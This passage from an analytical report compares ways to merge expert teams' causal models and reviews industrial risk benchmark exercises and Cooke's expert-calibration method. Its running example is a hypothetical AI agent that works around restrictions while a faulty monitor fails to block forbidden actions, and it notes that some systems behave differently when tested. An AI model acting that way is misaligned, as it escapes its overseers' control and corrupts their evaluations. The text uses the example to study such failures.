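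Their proof adds a term to the joint model that depends on both causes together and averages to zero over either one. Neither agent can detect it. The same thing can happen with an AI agent. Suppose a company runs a persistent version on half its tasks and an ordinary version on the rest, and half the task descriptions of each version are unclear. Team A finds workarounds in 40% of tasks with the persistent version and 20% with the ordinary one. Team B finds 40% with unclear instructions and 20% with clear ones. All three rows below match both reports:

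| How the causes combine | Neither present | Only one present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is as bad as both | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| The effects add up | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| They matter only together | 20% | 20% | 60% |

For tasks with both problems, fixing one does not reduce workarounds if the top row is right, but cuts them from 60% to 20% if the bottom row is right. Testing the agent on all four combinations would show which row is right. Neither team could learn this by repeating its own study on a larger scale.

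Russo and Somers show that assuming the effects are additive removes the ambiguity, as long as the agents exchange their estimated causal effects and not just summaries of the variation they observed. They illustrate this with studies of how teachers and neighbourhoods affect adult earnings. Growing up in a neighbourhood one standard deviation worse lowers earnings by about 9%. If the effects are additive, a child would need teachers about half a standard deviation better than usual in each of 13 school years to offset this. They defend the assumption for education but say that researchers should test it wherever joint data exist. The assumption is harder to defend for AI hazards, because the AND and OR gates of a fault tree do not combine effects additively.

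Merging can still rule out some models. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about single cases, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered without treatment. An incident investigator asks the same kind of question about whether an agent would have stopped if its instructions had been clear. Even a perfect trial leaves a range of possible answers, because it shows how often an outcome follows a cause but not in which cases the cause made the difference. With two independent yes-or-no causes of one outcome, the joint model has 16 possible response patterns, and the two separate studies supply at most eight independent constraints on them. That is too few to determine a single model, but some pairs of answers that are each consistent with their own study cannot both be true. Adding a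 second team's variable can therefore refute a claim that the first team's data alone could not, provided that both teams have the causal graph right.

### Confining a disagreement to one part

The models of Teams A and C are not even partially compatible, because both contain T, but T directly causes the workaround in Team A's model and has no effect in Team C's. The test detects this only if Team C keeps T in its model as a variable with no arrow to W. If Team C deleted T after rejecting it as a cause, its model would look like that of a team that had never considered training, and the test would wrongly allow the merger.

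Alrajeh and colleagues suggest splitting such models into smaller ones. Each submodel contains the equations for some of the variables and treats its inputs from the others as exogenous. The submodels must run in causal order, with no later one feeding back into an earlier one. In the invented case, one submodel covers how the workaround arises and another what happens afterwards. The models from Teams A and C still conflict on the first part, but all three teams' models are compatible on the second, where the merged equation is H = W ∧ M. A company can therefore conclude that repairing the monitor would prevent the harm, even if it hasn't settled what caused the workaround.

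Their example compares an expert on a Pennsylvania prison with an expert on the Texas prison system. Both attribute radicalisation to order in the prison, the boundary between prisoners and radical groups outside, and missionary leadership among the prisoners. One expert explains order by corruption, lax management and prisoners moving about freely, and the other by rapid growth in numbers, prisoners helping to keep order, and deprivation. But the experts' submodels for the boundary are fully compatible, so a policymaker can conclude that changing the rules on street clothing or religious services would affect the boundary in both models.

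They also apply the idea to British inquiries into two child deaths, where the submodels for the police, the courts and the medical system recurred. An intervention in a submodel that appears in several cases is likely to help in all of them. An AI developer could similarly reuse a submodel of its monitoring system from one incident to the next. Splitting a model works best when the parts have few connections between them, so it would be less useful for an agent whose training shapes both how it acts and how well it evades the monitor.

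Checking compatibility can be slow for large models. If each equation is a complete table of values, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the tables, but each added yes-or-no variable doubles that size. If the equations are compact formulas, the problem is co-NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. An analyst can check the conditions by hand for a few teams with small models.

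### Does the method escape the impossibility theorem?

Bradley and colleagues proved that no voting rule can meet all four of their conditions. Alrajeh and colleagues reply that their method meets all of them except neutrality between including an arrow and leaving it out. When two models have the same variables, the method includes an arrow only if both models contain it.

This reply is wrong about what the method gives up. The theorem concerns experts who all use the same variables. In that case, MI1 requires identical direct causes and the remaining conditions require identical equations, so two models are compatible only if they are identical. When the experts' models are compatible, the method returns the model they all already accept. The method is neutral in Bradley and colleagues' formal sense, which requires that reversing every expert's view of an arrow reverses the result. Bias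 could appear only where the experts disagree about an arrow, and then the method returns no merged model.

Alrajeh and colleagues say that their merger satisfies universal domain, but it breaks that condition because it is undefined for many combinations of loop-free graphs. Bradley and colleagues had already considered limiting the inputs and requiring unanimity, among other ways out.

The method mainly helps teams that study different variables, a case the theorem does not cover. When models conflict, it produces a list of candidate models with probabilities rather than one agreed graph.

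### When one team's model "can explain" another's

Friedenberg and Halpern replace dominance with a relation that uses the focus function 𝒢, the list of causes each expert considered for each variable. Model M₁ *can explain* model M₂ on V if three things hold:

- V has the same possible values in both models.
- Expert 1 considered every cause of V that expert 2 considered, or 𝒢₂(V) ⊆ 𝒢₁(V).
- For every way of setting the causes in 𝒢₂(V), and every value of V that M₂ then allows, M₁ has some context in which the same setting produces the same value.

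The merged model takes V's equation from the model that can explain the other. In the chemistry example, it takes the equation for the reaction from the expert who tracked temperature in that reaction, and the equation for the production of the reactant from the other expert. Under the dominance test, the two models would be incompatible.

Team C's model can also explain Team A's model of W. Both treat W as present or absent, and Team A's list {T} is contained in Team C's list {T, I}. Team A reports that the workaround occurs when T = 1 and not when T = 0. In Team C's model, W = I, so it would reproduce both results if the instructions were unclear whenever training was persistent and clear whenever it was not. The merged model therefore uses Team C's equation, which omits trained persistence.

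This definition lets Team C prevail too easily. It allows a different context for each setting, so the variable I can take whatever value is needed to match Team A's result. Team C could have explained any finding about T in the same way, even that persistence prevents workarounds. Team C's explanation would be false if Team A had kept the task description fixed while varying the training, but the test doesn't include checking whether it did. Team C would also prevail if it had run no experiment and had only briefly discussed training before dismissing it. Team A could block the merger by listing I as a cause it had rejected, since Team C could not then explain a workaround that occurred with clear instructions. Both teams therefore have a reason to claim that they considered more causes than they did.

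As a partial safeguard, Friedenberg and Halpern suggest counting how many contexts an explanation needs. The chemistry explanation needs only one, cool weather. Another of their examples needs about thirty, with a hidden variable taking exactly the right value in each, and they would hesitate to accept it. Team C's explanation of W needs two, so a user who allowed only one context would reject it, but it would pass a more lenient limit. The count tends to stay small when variables are yes-or-no, so it is a weak safeguard in simple models.

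Merging them can also fail in ways that full compatibility rules out. Two loop-free models can form a loop when combined, which an analyst can check for by laying one graph over the other. In other cases, each model can explain the other on some variables, but the merged model cannot account for both sets of findings. Friedenberg and Halpern then declare the models incompatible and call for more experiments.

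Teams A and B are incompatible under this relation because neither team's list for W contains the other's. A and B can merge under partial compatibility, while Teams A and C can merge only under "can explain". Friedenberg and Halpern accept that no single test suits every disagreement and advise users to find out why the experts differ before choosing a test.

### Weighting what cannot be merged

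To handle conflicting models, Alrajeh and colleagues ask the user how confident they are that each expert is right. Let pᵢ be the confidence in expert i. For each set K of experts, the rule calculates the probability that exactly those experts are right, treating the confidences as independent:

p(K) = (product of pᵢ for experts in K) × (product of 1 − pⱼ for experts not in K)

The method discards every set whose models are incompatible, since those models cannot all be right. It then divides the probabilities of the remaining sets by their sum, N, so that they add up to 1.

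They apply this to a version of the famine example with three experts:

- Expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields.
- Expert 2 thinks that conflict causes famine directly.
- Expert 3 agrees with Expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes conflict.

The user's confidences are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Experts 2 and 3 are compatible with each other, but Expert 1 is compatible with neither.

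| Experts who are right | Calculation | Product | Divided by N = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 2 only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 only | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The probability that an intervention works is the sum of the probabilities of the models in which it works. Merging Expert 2's model with Expert 3's gives Expert 3's model again, so that model has a total probability of 54%. If reducing corruption would prevent famine in Expert 3's model, the probability that it would succeed is 54%. The user can weigh that probability against the cost.

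Friedenberg and Halpern adapt the rule to penalise strained explanations, for example by dividing each product by the number of contexts the merger needs. In one of their examples, this lowers the probability of a merged model that needs four contexts from 47% to 28%.

### The three teams, weighted

Suppose the company's confidence is 0.5 in Team A, 0.6 in Team B and 0.3 in Team C. If it accepts partial compatibility, it can merge Team A's model with Team B's, or Team B's with Team C's. Team A's and Team C's models conflict.

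| Teams that are right | Calculation | Product | Divided by N = 0.71 | Causes of the workaround | Does the monitor matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.14 | 20% | T | no |
| B only | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.21 | 30% | I | yes |
| C only | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.06 | 8% | I | no |
| A and B | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.21 | 30% | T and I | yes |
| B and C | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.09 | 13% | I | yes |

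Trained persistence has a causal role if Team A is right, alone or with Team B. The probability of this is (0.14 + 0.21)/0.71, or 49%. Unclear instructions have a causal role in every row except the first, so the probability that they have one is 0.57/0.71, or 80%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because both causes have a role if Teams A and B are both right.

The probability that a remedy would work has to be calculated separately. Suppose that when Teams A and B are both right, both problems are present and, as Team C's experiment suggests, either alone is enough to cause the workaround. Rewriting the instructions would then prevent the workaround only if training has no role, and the probability of that is 51%. Retraining alone has a 20% chance of working. Repairing the monitor has a 72% chance of preventing the harm, which makes it the best single remedy, although only one team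 thought of it.

The calculation also raises the company's confidence in Team B from 60% to 72% and lowers its confidence in Team C from 30% to 21%. Team B gains because its model conflicts with no other team's, but it avoids a conflict with Team A only because it never considered training. A team can therefore gain weight by considering fewer factors. If Team B had considered training and rejected it, its model would conflict with Team A's, and the probability that persistence has a role would fall from 49% to 28%.

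The choice of compatibility test has a similar effect:

| Test | Teams that can merge | Persistence has a role | Unclear instructions have a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compatibility | A with B, B with C | 49% | 80% |
| Full compatibility | B with C | 28% | 72% |
| "Can explain" | A with C, B with C | 25% | 75% |

Alrajeh and colleagues state the weighting rule for full compatibility, so the 49% figure depends on extending it to merged models with blanks. The bottom row also requires reading the confidences differently. For Friedenberg and Halpern, confidence in Team A means confidence that it observed what it reported, even if its explanation is wrong. A company might well be surer of that than of Team A's model. Unclear instructions come out ahead under all three tests, but the difference between 25% and 49% would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to pay for retraining.

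### What the weights assume

The method assumes that teams mean the same thing by the same variable. Even when they do, they may describe it in different detail, as when one team has a single variable for monitor failure and another separates a silent alarm from an ignored one. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, address this by mapping detailed models into parts of a coarser one. In their example, one forest study treats deer as a single population and another separates red deer from fallow deer, so the analyst combines the two kinds before merging. To test the mapping, they calculate an intervention's effect in the detailed model and then simplify the result. They compare this with simplifying first and calculating the effect in the coarse model. If the answers differ, the coarse variable has lost a distinction that affects the result.

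The rule also assumes that at least one team is right. In the three-team case, the probability that all of them are wrong is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.14, and the rule discards that possibility. If the company kept it, the possibility that all three teams are wrong would have a probability of 16%, and the figures for persistence and unclear instructions would fall to 41% and 67%. Keeping it is wiser in hazard analysis, because the real cause may be one that nobody has listed.

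Multiplying the confidences is correct only if whether one team is right is independent of whether the others are, apart from the conflicts between their models. This assumption fails if one team copied another's work. The rule also uses the confidences as given, so overstated ones distort every probability in the table.

A single confidence score for each team is crude. In Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, 20 participants judged the causal links in a small medical network. Some gave extreme scores throughout, while others varied their scores from link to link. Lin and colleagues argue that an expert may be reliable about some links and ignorant of others, and may be confident without being accurate. A user who splits the models into parts could assign a separate confidence to each part, for example by trusting Team A about training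 but not about monitoring.

The rule also works badly when a team is unsure of its own model. If an expert is torn between two models, Alrajeh and colleagues replace that expert with two and divide the confidence between them. If the user has 60% confidence in an expert who gives equal weight to two incompatible models, the rule treats this as two independent experts at 30% each. The chance that exactly one is right is 0.42, and the chance that neither is right is 0.49. The rule discards the remaining 0.09, the chance that both are right, and rescales the rest. The expert's doubt alone therefore lowers the user's confidence from 60% to 46%. Treating the two models as alternatives, with 30% for each and 40% for neither, would avoid this.

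*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), a study of fairness in automated decisions, rejects the premise that competing models must be reduced to one before anybody draws a conclusion, because this treats disagreement as noise. It proposes measuring how much the conclusions differ from model to model. The weighting rule partly allows for this, since it keeps the candidate models separate until the user adds up their probabilities. In the three-team case, the company could report that repairing the monitor prevents the harm in three of the five candidate models and has no effect in the other two. That statement does not depend on the confidences, and it shows that the next thing to test is whether a working monitor would have blocked the action.

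## Benchmark exercises: several teams analyse the same plant

Theory can show how combining causal models goes wrong, but not how much competent teams' models usually differ. The closest direct evidence on that comes from industrial safety, where the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has organised benchmark exercises since the 1980s. In these exercises, several teams independently analyse the same plant and then compare results.

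### One ammonia store, seven teams

One of the most detailed exercises was ASSURANCE, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries each analysed the risks of the same real plant, which stored ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. The teams came from a regulator, a university, a consultancy and several research institutes. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and stations for unloading ships and trucks.

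The coordinators tried to give every team the same information. They distributed the plant's documents, arranged one site visit, circulated the answers to all questions and agreed common assumptions. To hide the plant's identity, they changed the descriptions of its surroundings and weather. They also assumed that more people lived nearby than really did, partly so that differences between the teams' results would be visible.

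The teams then searched for hazards. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams used exactly the same method. Some worked backwards from a release of ammonia, as in a fault tree. Others took one component at a time and asked what its failure could lead to, or went through the plant area by area with checklists based on past accidents. All seven teams found the most severe accidents, but each also listed some that other teams did not.

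The agreement on severe accidents is reassuring for planning what may be built near the plant, but less so for preventing accidents because, as Lauridsen and colleagues warn, the methods differ greatly in how well they find possible hazards and ways to prevent them. The teams also meant different things by labels such as "catastrophic event" and "likely event".

### How often would the same accident happen?

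The teams agreed on 11 reference accidents, such as the rupture of a particular tank, so that their results could be compared. Six teams took a *probabilistic* approach and estimated how many times a year each accident would happen. The seventh took a *deterministic* approach and gave no frequencies. The coordinators later specified some facts about the plant that the teams had interpreted differently, and asked for new estimates. The last two columns below show the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this clarification.

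| Accident | Lowest and highest first estimates (per year) | Ratio at first | Ratio with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
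| Pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, the teams disagreed mostly about what they were supposed to analyse. One team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, and estimated a break once in 50 million years. Another assumed 900 metres in constant use, and estimated a break once in about 6,000 years. Their failure rates per metre differed only by a factor of two. Once the coordinators told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, these two teams' estimates also differed by a factor of two.

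The truck's unloading arm was harder to analyse. One team split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. It found published failure data only for the first cause and had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. It estimated about one accident in 500 years, while the other five teams' estimates ranged from one in 170,000 years to one in nearly 7 million years.

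Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the spread would be much smaller without it. But the exercise gives no reason to think the team was wrong. The published rates that other teams used may or may not have included accidental truck movements, so a user who drops the highest estimate as an outlier could be discarding the only one that includes a real cause.

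The pooled estimate depends heavily on the pooling rule. With common assumptions, the six estimates have an arithmetic mean of about once in 2,800 years and a geometric mean of about once in 230,000 years. Three guesses by one team determine almost all of the arithmetic mean but have little effect on the geometric mean. Before choosing a rule, the user should ask the other five teams whether they considered a truck driving off.

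Common assumptions helped less than Lauridsen and colleagues suggest. They say the estimates still differed by factors of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck's arm, but their own figures show larger gaps for the ship's arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank. The gap for the truck's tank even widened, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

### Parameter, modelling, completeness and "operational" uncertainty

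The coordinators first sorted the differences into the three kinds that nuclear regulators use. *Parameter uncertainty* came from different numbers for the same event, *modelling uncertainty* from different ways of structuring the analysis, and *completeness uncertainty* from different lists of events. They could measure only parameter uncertainty. They could not isolate the effect of the models because that required putting the same inputs into all of them, and the teams' lists of basic events overlapped only in part.

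The coordinators could not tell structural disagreements from differences in scope. A list of the causes each team had considered and rejected, like the one Friedenberg and Halpern propose, would have helped.

Lauridsen and colleagues therefore add *"operational" uncertainty*, which comes from the analysts' choices and working conditions, such as which database a team uses, which physical model it applies, where it draws the system boundary, what its national regulator expects and how much time it has. Some teams took different failure rates from the same database because they disagreed about which entry fitted the plant. In the French team's report, *ASSURANCE ASSessment of the Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Hourtolou (2002) likewise names expert judgement as the most important source of variation.

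This category is useful because it separates disagreements that arise from a lack of knowledge from those that arise in doing the work. Nobody knew well how much refrigerated ammonia evaporates when it spills onto water, and the teams' assumptions ranged from 8% to 60%, a gap that only research could narrow. But the plant's staff could have told the teams the length of a pipe. The exercise probably exaggerated disagreements of this second kind, because the teams visited the plant only once and had to send their questions through the coordinators, whereas analysts normally work closely with a plant's staff.

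### Rankings agreed better than numbers

The probabilistic teams' frequency estimates varied widely, but the teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least frequent. In the first round, four of the six ranked the ship's unloading arm first. When they used common assumptions, all six did, although their estimates ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. This supports Jackson and colleagues' point that models can produce different amounts but similar priorities.

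One reason is that some teams were consistently more pessimistic than others. One team gave the highest first-round estimate for nine of the 11 accidents. A team that raises all its estimates by a similar factor still ranks them in the same order. This consistent pessimism is also a reason to average the teams' results rather than their separate steps.

The teams agreed less about the accidents below the top of the list. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all the probabilistic teams considered the rupture of a truck's tank least likely, but in their table one team has a lower figure for the 10-inch pipe. Under the common assumptions, another team moved the truck's tank from last place to fourth. Among the eight accidents that all six teams estimated, two teams ranked the truck's arm second and another ranked it seventh. So the exercise supports using the teams' joint judgement to pick the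 most frequent accident, but not to rank the whole list.

The deterministic team's ranking was almost the reverse. The team counted how many independent barriers had to fail before an accident could happen. It ranked accidents involving the ship's arm among the least likely, because they required more than three failures, and those involving the truck's tank among the most likely, because they required only one or two.

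The method goes wrong because it ignores how strong each barrier is. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten let through ten times as many accidents as a single barrier that fails one time in 10,000. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting the filters and monitors around a model without measuring how often each one fails. Agreement on rankings therefore depends on the teams ranking by the same quantity. Here that quantity was frequency alone, and a ranking by risk would also have to account for how many people each accident could harm.

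### From estimates to planning decisions

The teams also calculated how far from the plant an accident could kill people, and their results depended most on how they defined the accident. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole tank disappeared and released its contents at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. When Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty in the final risk, they gave the top score only to the definition of the scenario.

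Planners use such calculations to decide how close to a plant people may live. Under a *consequence-based* approach, as in France, they look at how far the harm from a chosen accident would reach. The teams' estimates of how far lethal effects would extend ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres for the rupture of a pressurised tank, and from 65 metres to 10 kilometres for a ship's tank.

Under a *risk-based* approach, as in the Netherlands, planners also consider how likely the accidents are. They draw a line around the plant at which a person who stayed there all year would have a given chance of being killed. The Dutch limit was 1 in 100,000 a year for existing plants and 1 in a million for new ones. Five teams produced comparable lines. The average distance of each team's line from the plant ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres for the limit on existing plants, and from 820 to 1,676 metres for the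 limit on new ones.

The choice of team could therefore affect a planning decision more than the choice between the French and Dutch approaches. But the twofold range for new plants is small compared with the spread in some of the underlying frequencies, partly because the line reflects all the accidents together, so an extreme estimate for one accident may not move it far.

All the teams that calculated the risk of accidents killing many people found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit. Under this limit, accidents with N or more deaths must happen less often than 10⁻³/N² times a year, which allows 10 deaths at a frequency of once in 100,000 years. The teams' figures for that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000. A wide spread doesn't affect whether a plant passes if all of it lies on one side of the limit. But the coordinators had deliberately exaggerated the population near the plant,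 which raised every estimate, and the teams would probably have disagreed about a plant closer to the limit.

### The earlier exercises

ASSURANCE followed an exercise from 1988 to 1990 in which 11 teams analysed an ammonia plant. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) write in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed greatly but that the organisers could not trace the sources of the differences in enough detail. Most teams had searched for hazards by analysing the process systematically, while four had listed every plausible break in a pipe or component. Even teams that used the same approach got different results. Because of this experience, ASSURANCE compared the teams after each stage instead of only at the end.

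The Joint Research Centre also ran four exercises on nuclear reliability. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists them as systems reliability, common cause failure, human reliability and sequences of events. In an early exercise on systems reliability, the error range each team put around its own estimate was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates (Amendola, 1986, as reported by Lauridsen and colleagues).

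If two teams' ranges do not overlap, at least one of them misses the true value. Averaging the widths would hide this, because the average of several narrow ranges is still narrow. A more cautious combined range would at least cover every team's central estimate. A user with only one team's analysis is worse off, because they cannot tell from it how much another team's answer would have differed.

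In the exercise on common cause failure, ten teams worked on the same problems about the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the task as identifying, modelling and quantifying dependent failures, in which a single cause can disable several components meant to back each other up. A single cause can likewise disable both a filter and a monitor that run on the same AI model.

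The human reliability exercise is a closer parallel to AI, because people can fail in more ways than pumps can. Fifteen teams from eleven countries estimated how often staff at a German nuclear plant would make mistakes in routine tests and in responding to a loss of outside power (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). In the first phase, each team used its own method, and the teams divided the routine tests into such different steps that hardly any comparison was possible.

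The organisers then narrowed the problem to two errors, failing to notice a faulty check valve and leaving venting valves open after a test. In a third phase they supplied the complete model and asked only for the probabilities, so any remaining differences had to come from how the teams assigned them. Someone comparing causal models of AI harm could use the same sequence to find out how much of a disagreement comes from the models' structure and how much from their parameters.

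### A comparison with measured answers

In almost all these exercises, nobody could say which team was right. A plant might run for its whole life without a tank rupture, which would be consistent with both an estimate of once in 10,000 years and one of once in 10 million. Agreement between teams does not prove accuracy either. Using common assumptions, three ASSURANCE teams gave the same frequency for a leak in the main feed pipe because they all applied the same failure rate per metre. An error in that rate would have made all three estimates wrong.

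Some later studies compared estimates with observations. *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*, by Boring, Forester and colleagues, describes one that compared predictions of human error with the performance of real nuclear plant crews in a simulator. With one exception, only one team applied each method, so it was hard to tell a poor method from a poor application of it. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams used each method.

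For ammonia, an international comparison from 2021 to 2024 tested the part of the analysis that predicts how a released cloud spreads. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports that 21 groups submitted 27 sets of predictions for two series of outdoor trials from the 1980s and 1990s. In those trials, researchers released ammonia and measured its concentration with arcs of sensors at different distances downwind. The groups received descriptions of each release and predicted the highest concentration on each arc.

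At any given distance, the predictions spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Most models still fell within commonly used accuracy limits when they had appropriate inputs. No type of model was best, and some simple charts based on past experiments matched the data about as well as some detailed fluid-flow simulations.

Groups that used the same model mostly got different answers, which fits the idea of "operational" uncertainty. Five groups, for example, ran versions of a program called PHAST, so it would be a mistake to treat "the PHAST result" as one opinion. It would also be a mistake to assume that a more elaborate model must be more accurate.

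The inputs needed several rounds of work too. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise* records that the coordinators issued three more documents after their instructions. One revised the inputs after some predictions proved sensitive to the assumed shape of the vapour source. This work was needed even though the exercise had a narrow physical question and published experimental data.

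The comparison is still an easier test than a full hazard analysis. The groups knew that a release had happened and how large it was, so they did not have to identify accidents or estimate their frequency, which is where ASSURANCE found the largest differences. The measurements had also been public for decades, so the groups were not predicting unknown results.

### How far this carries over to AI

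The ASSURANCE teams had engineering drawings, a list of components and handbooks of failure rates, which teams analysing an AI system usually lack. They were also all looking for ways one known substance could escape. An AI agent can cause harm in many ways, and its developers cannot list its internal components with a known set of failures for each. The finding that every team identified the most severe accidents is the one least likely to hold for AI systems, because it depended on decades of experience with ammonia, some of it already written into checklists.

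An exercise on a newer technology suggests what happens without that experience. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, nine partners examined an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station. They could choose their own methods, and their results varied so much that the organisers added a second stage with fixed scenarios. One team placed more than 20 scenarios in the red zone of its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, while another placed every scenario in the green zone.

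The two teams had divided their scales differently, so that contrast doesn't show that they disagreed about whether the station was safe. Two AI developers that each classify a risk as "high" or "low" could likewise give it different ratings while holding the same view of the system.

The hydrogen teams also disagreed on substance. Their estimates of the probability that a leaked cloud would not ignite ranged from 0 to 0.85. Two teams that cited the same project report gave 0 and 0.76, though one also drew on another source. When evidence is thin, teams that share a source can still disagree, and their choice of method can greatly affect the estimate.

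Other problems would probably be almost the same for AI. Teams estimating harm from an AI agent need to agree on the equivalent of a pipe's length and hours of use: which version of the agent they are analysing, which tools it can reach, how many tasks it performs and what counts as harm. Suppose two teams agree that the agent works around a restriction once in 10,000 tasks. If one assumes 1,000 tasks a year and the other assumes a million, the first will estimate one workaround every ten years and the second 100 every year. No pooling rule can correct that difference, but the teams can resolve it with a short conversation about how many tasks the agent performs.

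AI systems are easier to test than ammonia plants in one respect. Nobody can test thousands of storage tanks to see how often they rupture, but a developer can run the same agent on thousands of tasks and count how often its monitor fails to block a forbidden action. Organisers could collect several teams' estimates of such a failure rate before running the test, then see which team was closest as well as how far apart the teams were. The results would apply only to conditions like those in the test, and some systems behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The results would also leave out any pathway to harm that none of the teams had thought to test.

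## Tests against known answers: calibration and weighting

Teams in the industrial exercises put narrow error ranges around estimates that differed widely, and usually nobody could say who was right. An analyst can partly address this problem by also asking each team questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. The analyst can then use the results to judge how far to trust each team's stated confidence, and some methods also use them to decide how much weight each team gets.

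### Calibration and informativeness

Suppose a developer runs 20 monitors and asks several teams what percentage of forbidden actions each monitor will miss. For each monitor, a team gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the true percentage is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The range from the low figure to the high one is the team's 90% interval. The developer then measures the true percentages.

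A team is well calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true rate about 90% of the time, or for about 18 of the 20 monitors here. A team whose intervals contain only 12 is overconfident. But a team could capture nearly every true rate by answering "between 1% and 99%" every time, so *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) pairs calibration with *informativeness*, which is higher when the intervals are narrower.

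### Cooke's classical model

In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to combine these two qualities into a weight for each expert. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe the method, known as the *classical model*. It works in the same way for teams as for individual experts:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field, typically about ten. The experts must not know the answers.
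2. Each expert gives low, middle and high figures for the test questions and for the questions of real interest.
3. The analyst works out a *calibration score*. An expert's three figures divide the scale into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck.
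4. The analyst works out an *information score*, which compares the expert's answer with one spread evenly over the plausible range. That range covers every expert's figures and the true answer, plus 10% at each end.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.
6. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries several, scores each resulting pool on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the best.
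7. For the questions of real interest, the analyst takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Let N be the number of test questions, pₖ the share of true answers that should fall in bin k, sₖ the share that did, and rₖ the fraction of the plausible range that the bin covers. Then:

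- T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)
- Calibration score = the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least T
- Information score = the average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

The table applies them to three invented teams and the 20 monitors. For simplicity, each team's interval has the same width every time and is centered in a range from 0 to 100%.

| Team | True rates in each bin (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Inside the 90% interval | Interval width | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
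|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 | 40 points | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 | 20 points | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 |
| Skewed | 1, 15, 3, 1 | 18 | 40 points | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

Without a cut-off, the careful team gets 93% of the weight, the skewed team 5% and the overconfident team 2%. With a cut-off of 0.05, the careful team gets all of it. The overconfident team's intervals are half as wide as the careful team's, which doubles its information score, but its calibration score is about a hundred times lower. Calibration dominates the weighting in real panels too. Colson and Cooke say that calibration scores typically vary over four orders of magnitude among five experts who answer ten questions.

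The skewed team's intervals contained the true rate most often. The team scores badly because 15 of the true rates fell between its low and middle figures, so its middle figures are usually too high. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) warn in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that an expert can have almost perfect 90% intervals and still fail Cooke's test. Someone who mainly wants the true rates to fall inside the intervals might reasonably weight the teams differently.

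### Performance weights against equal weights

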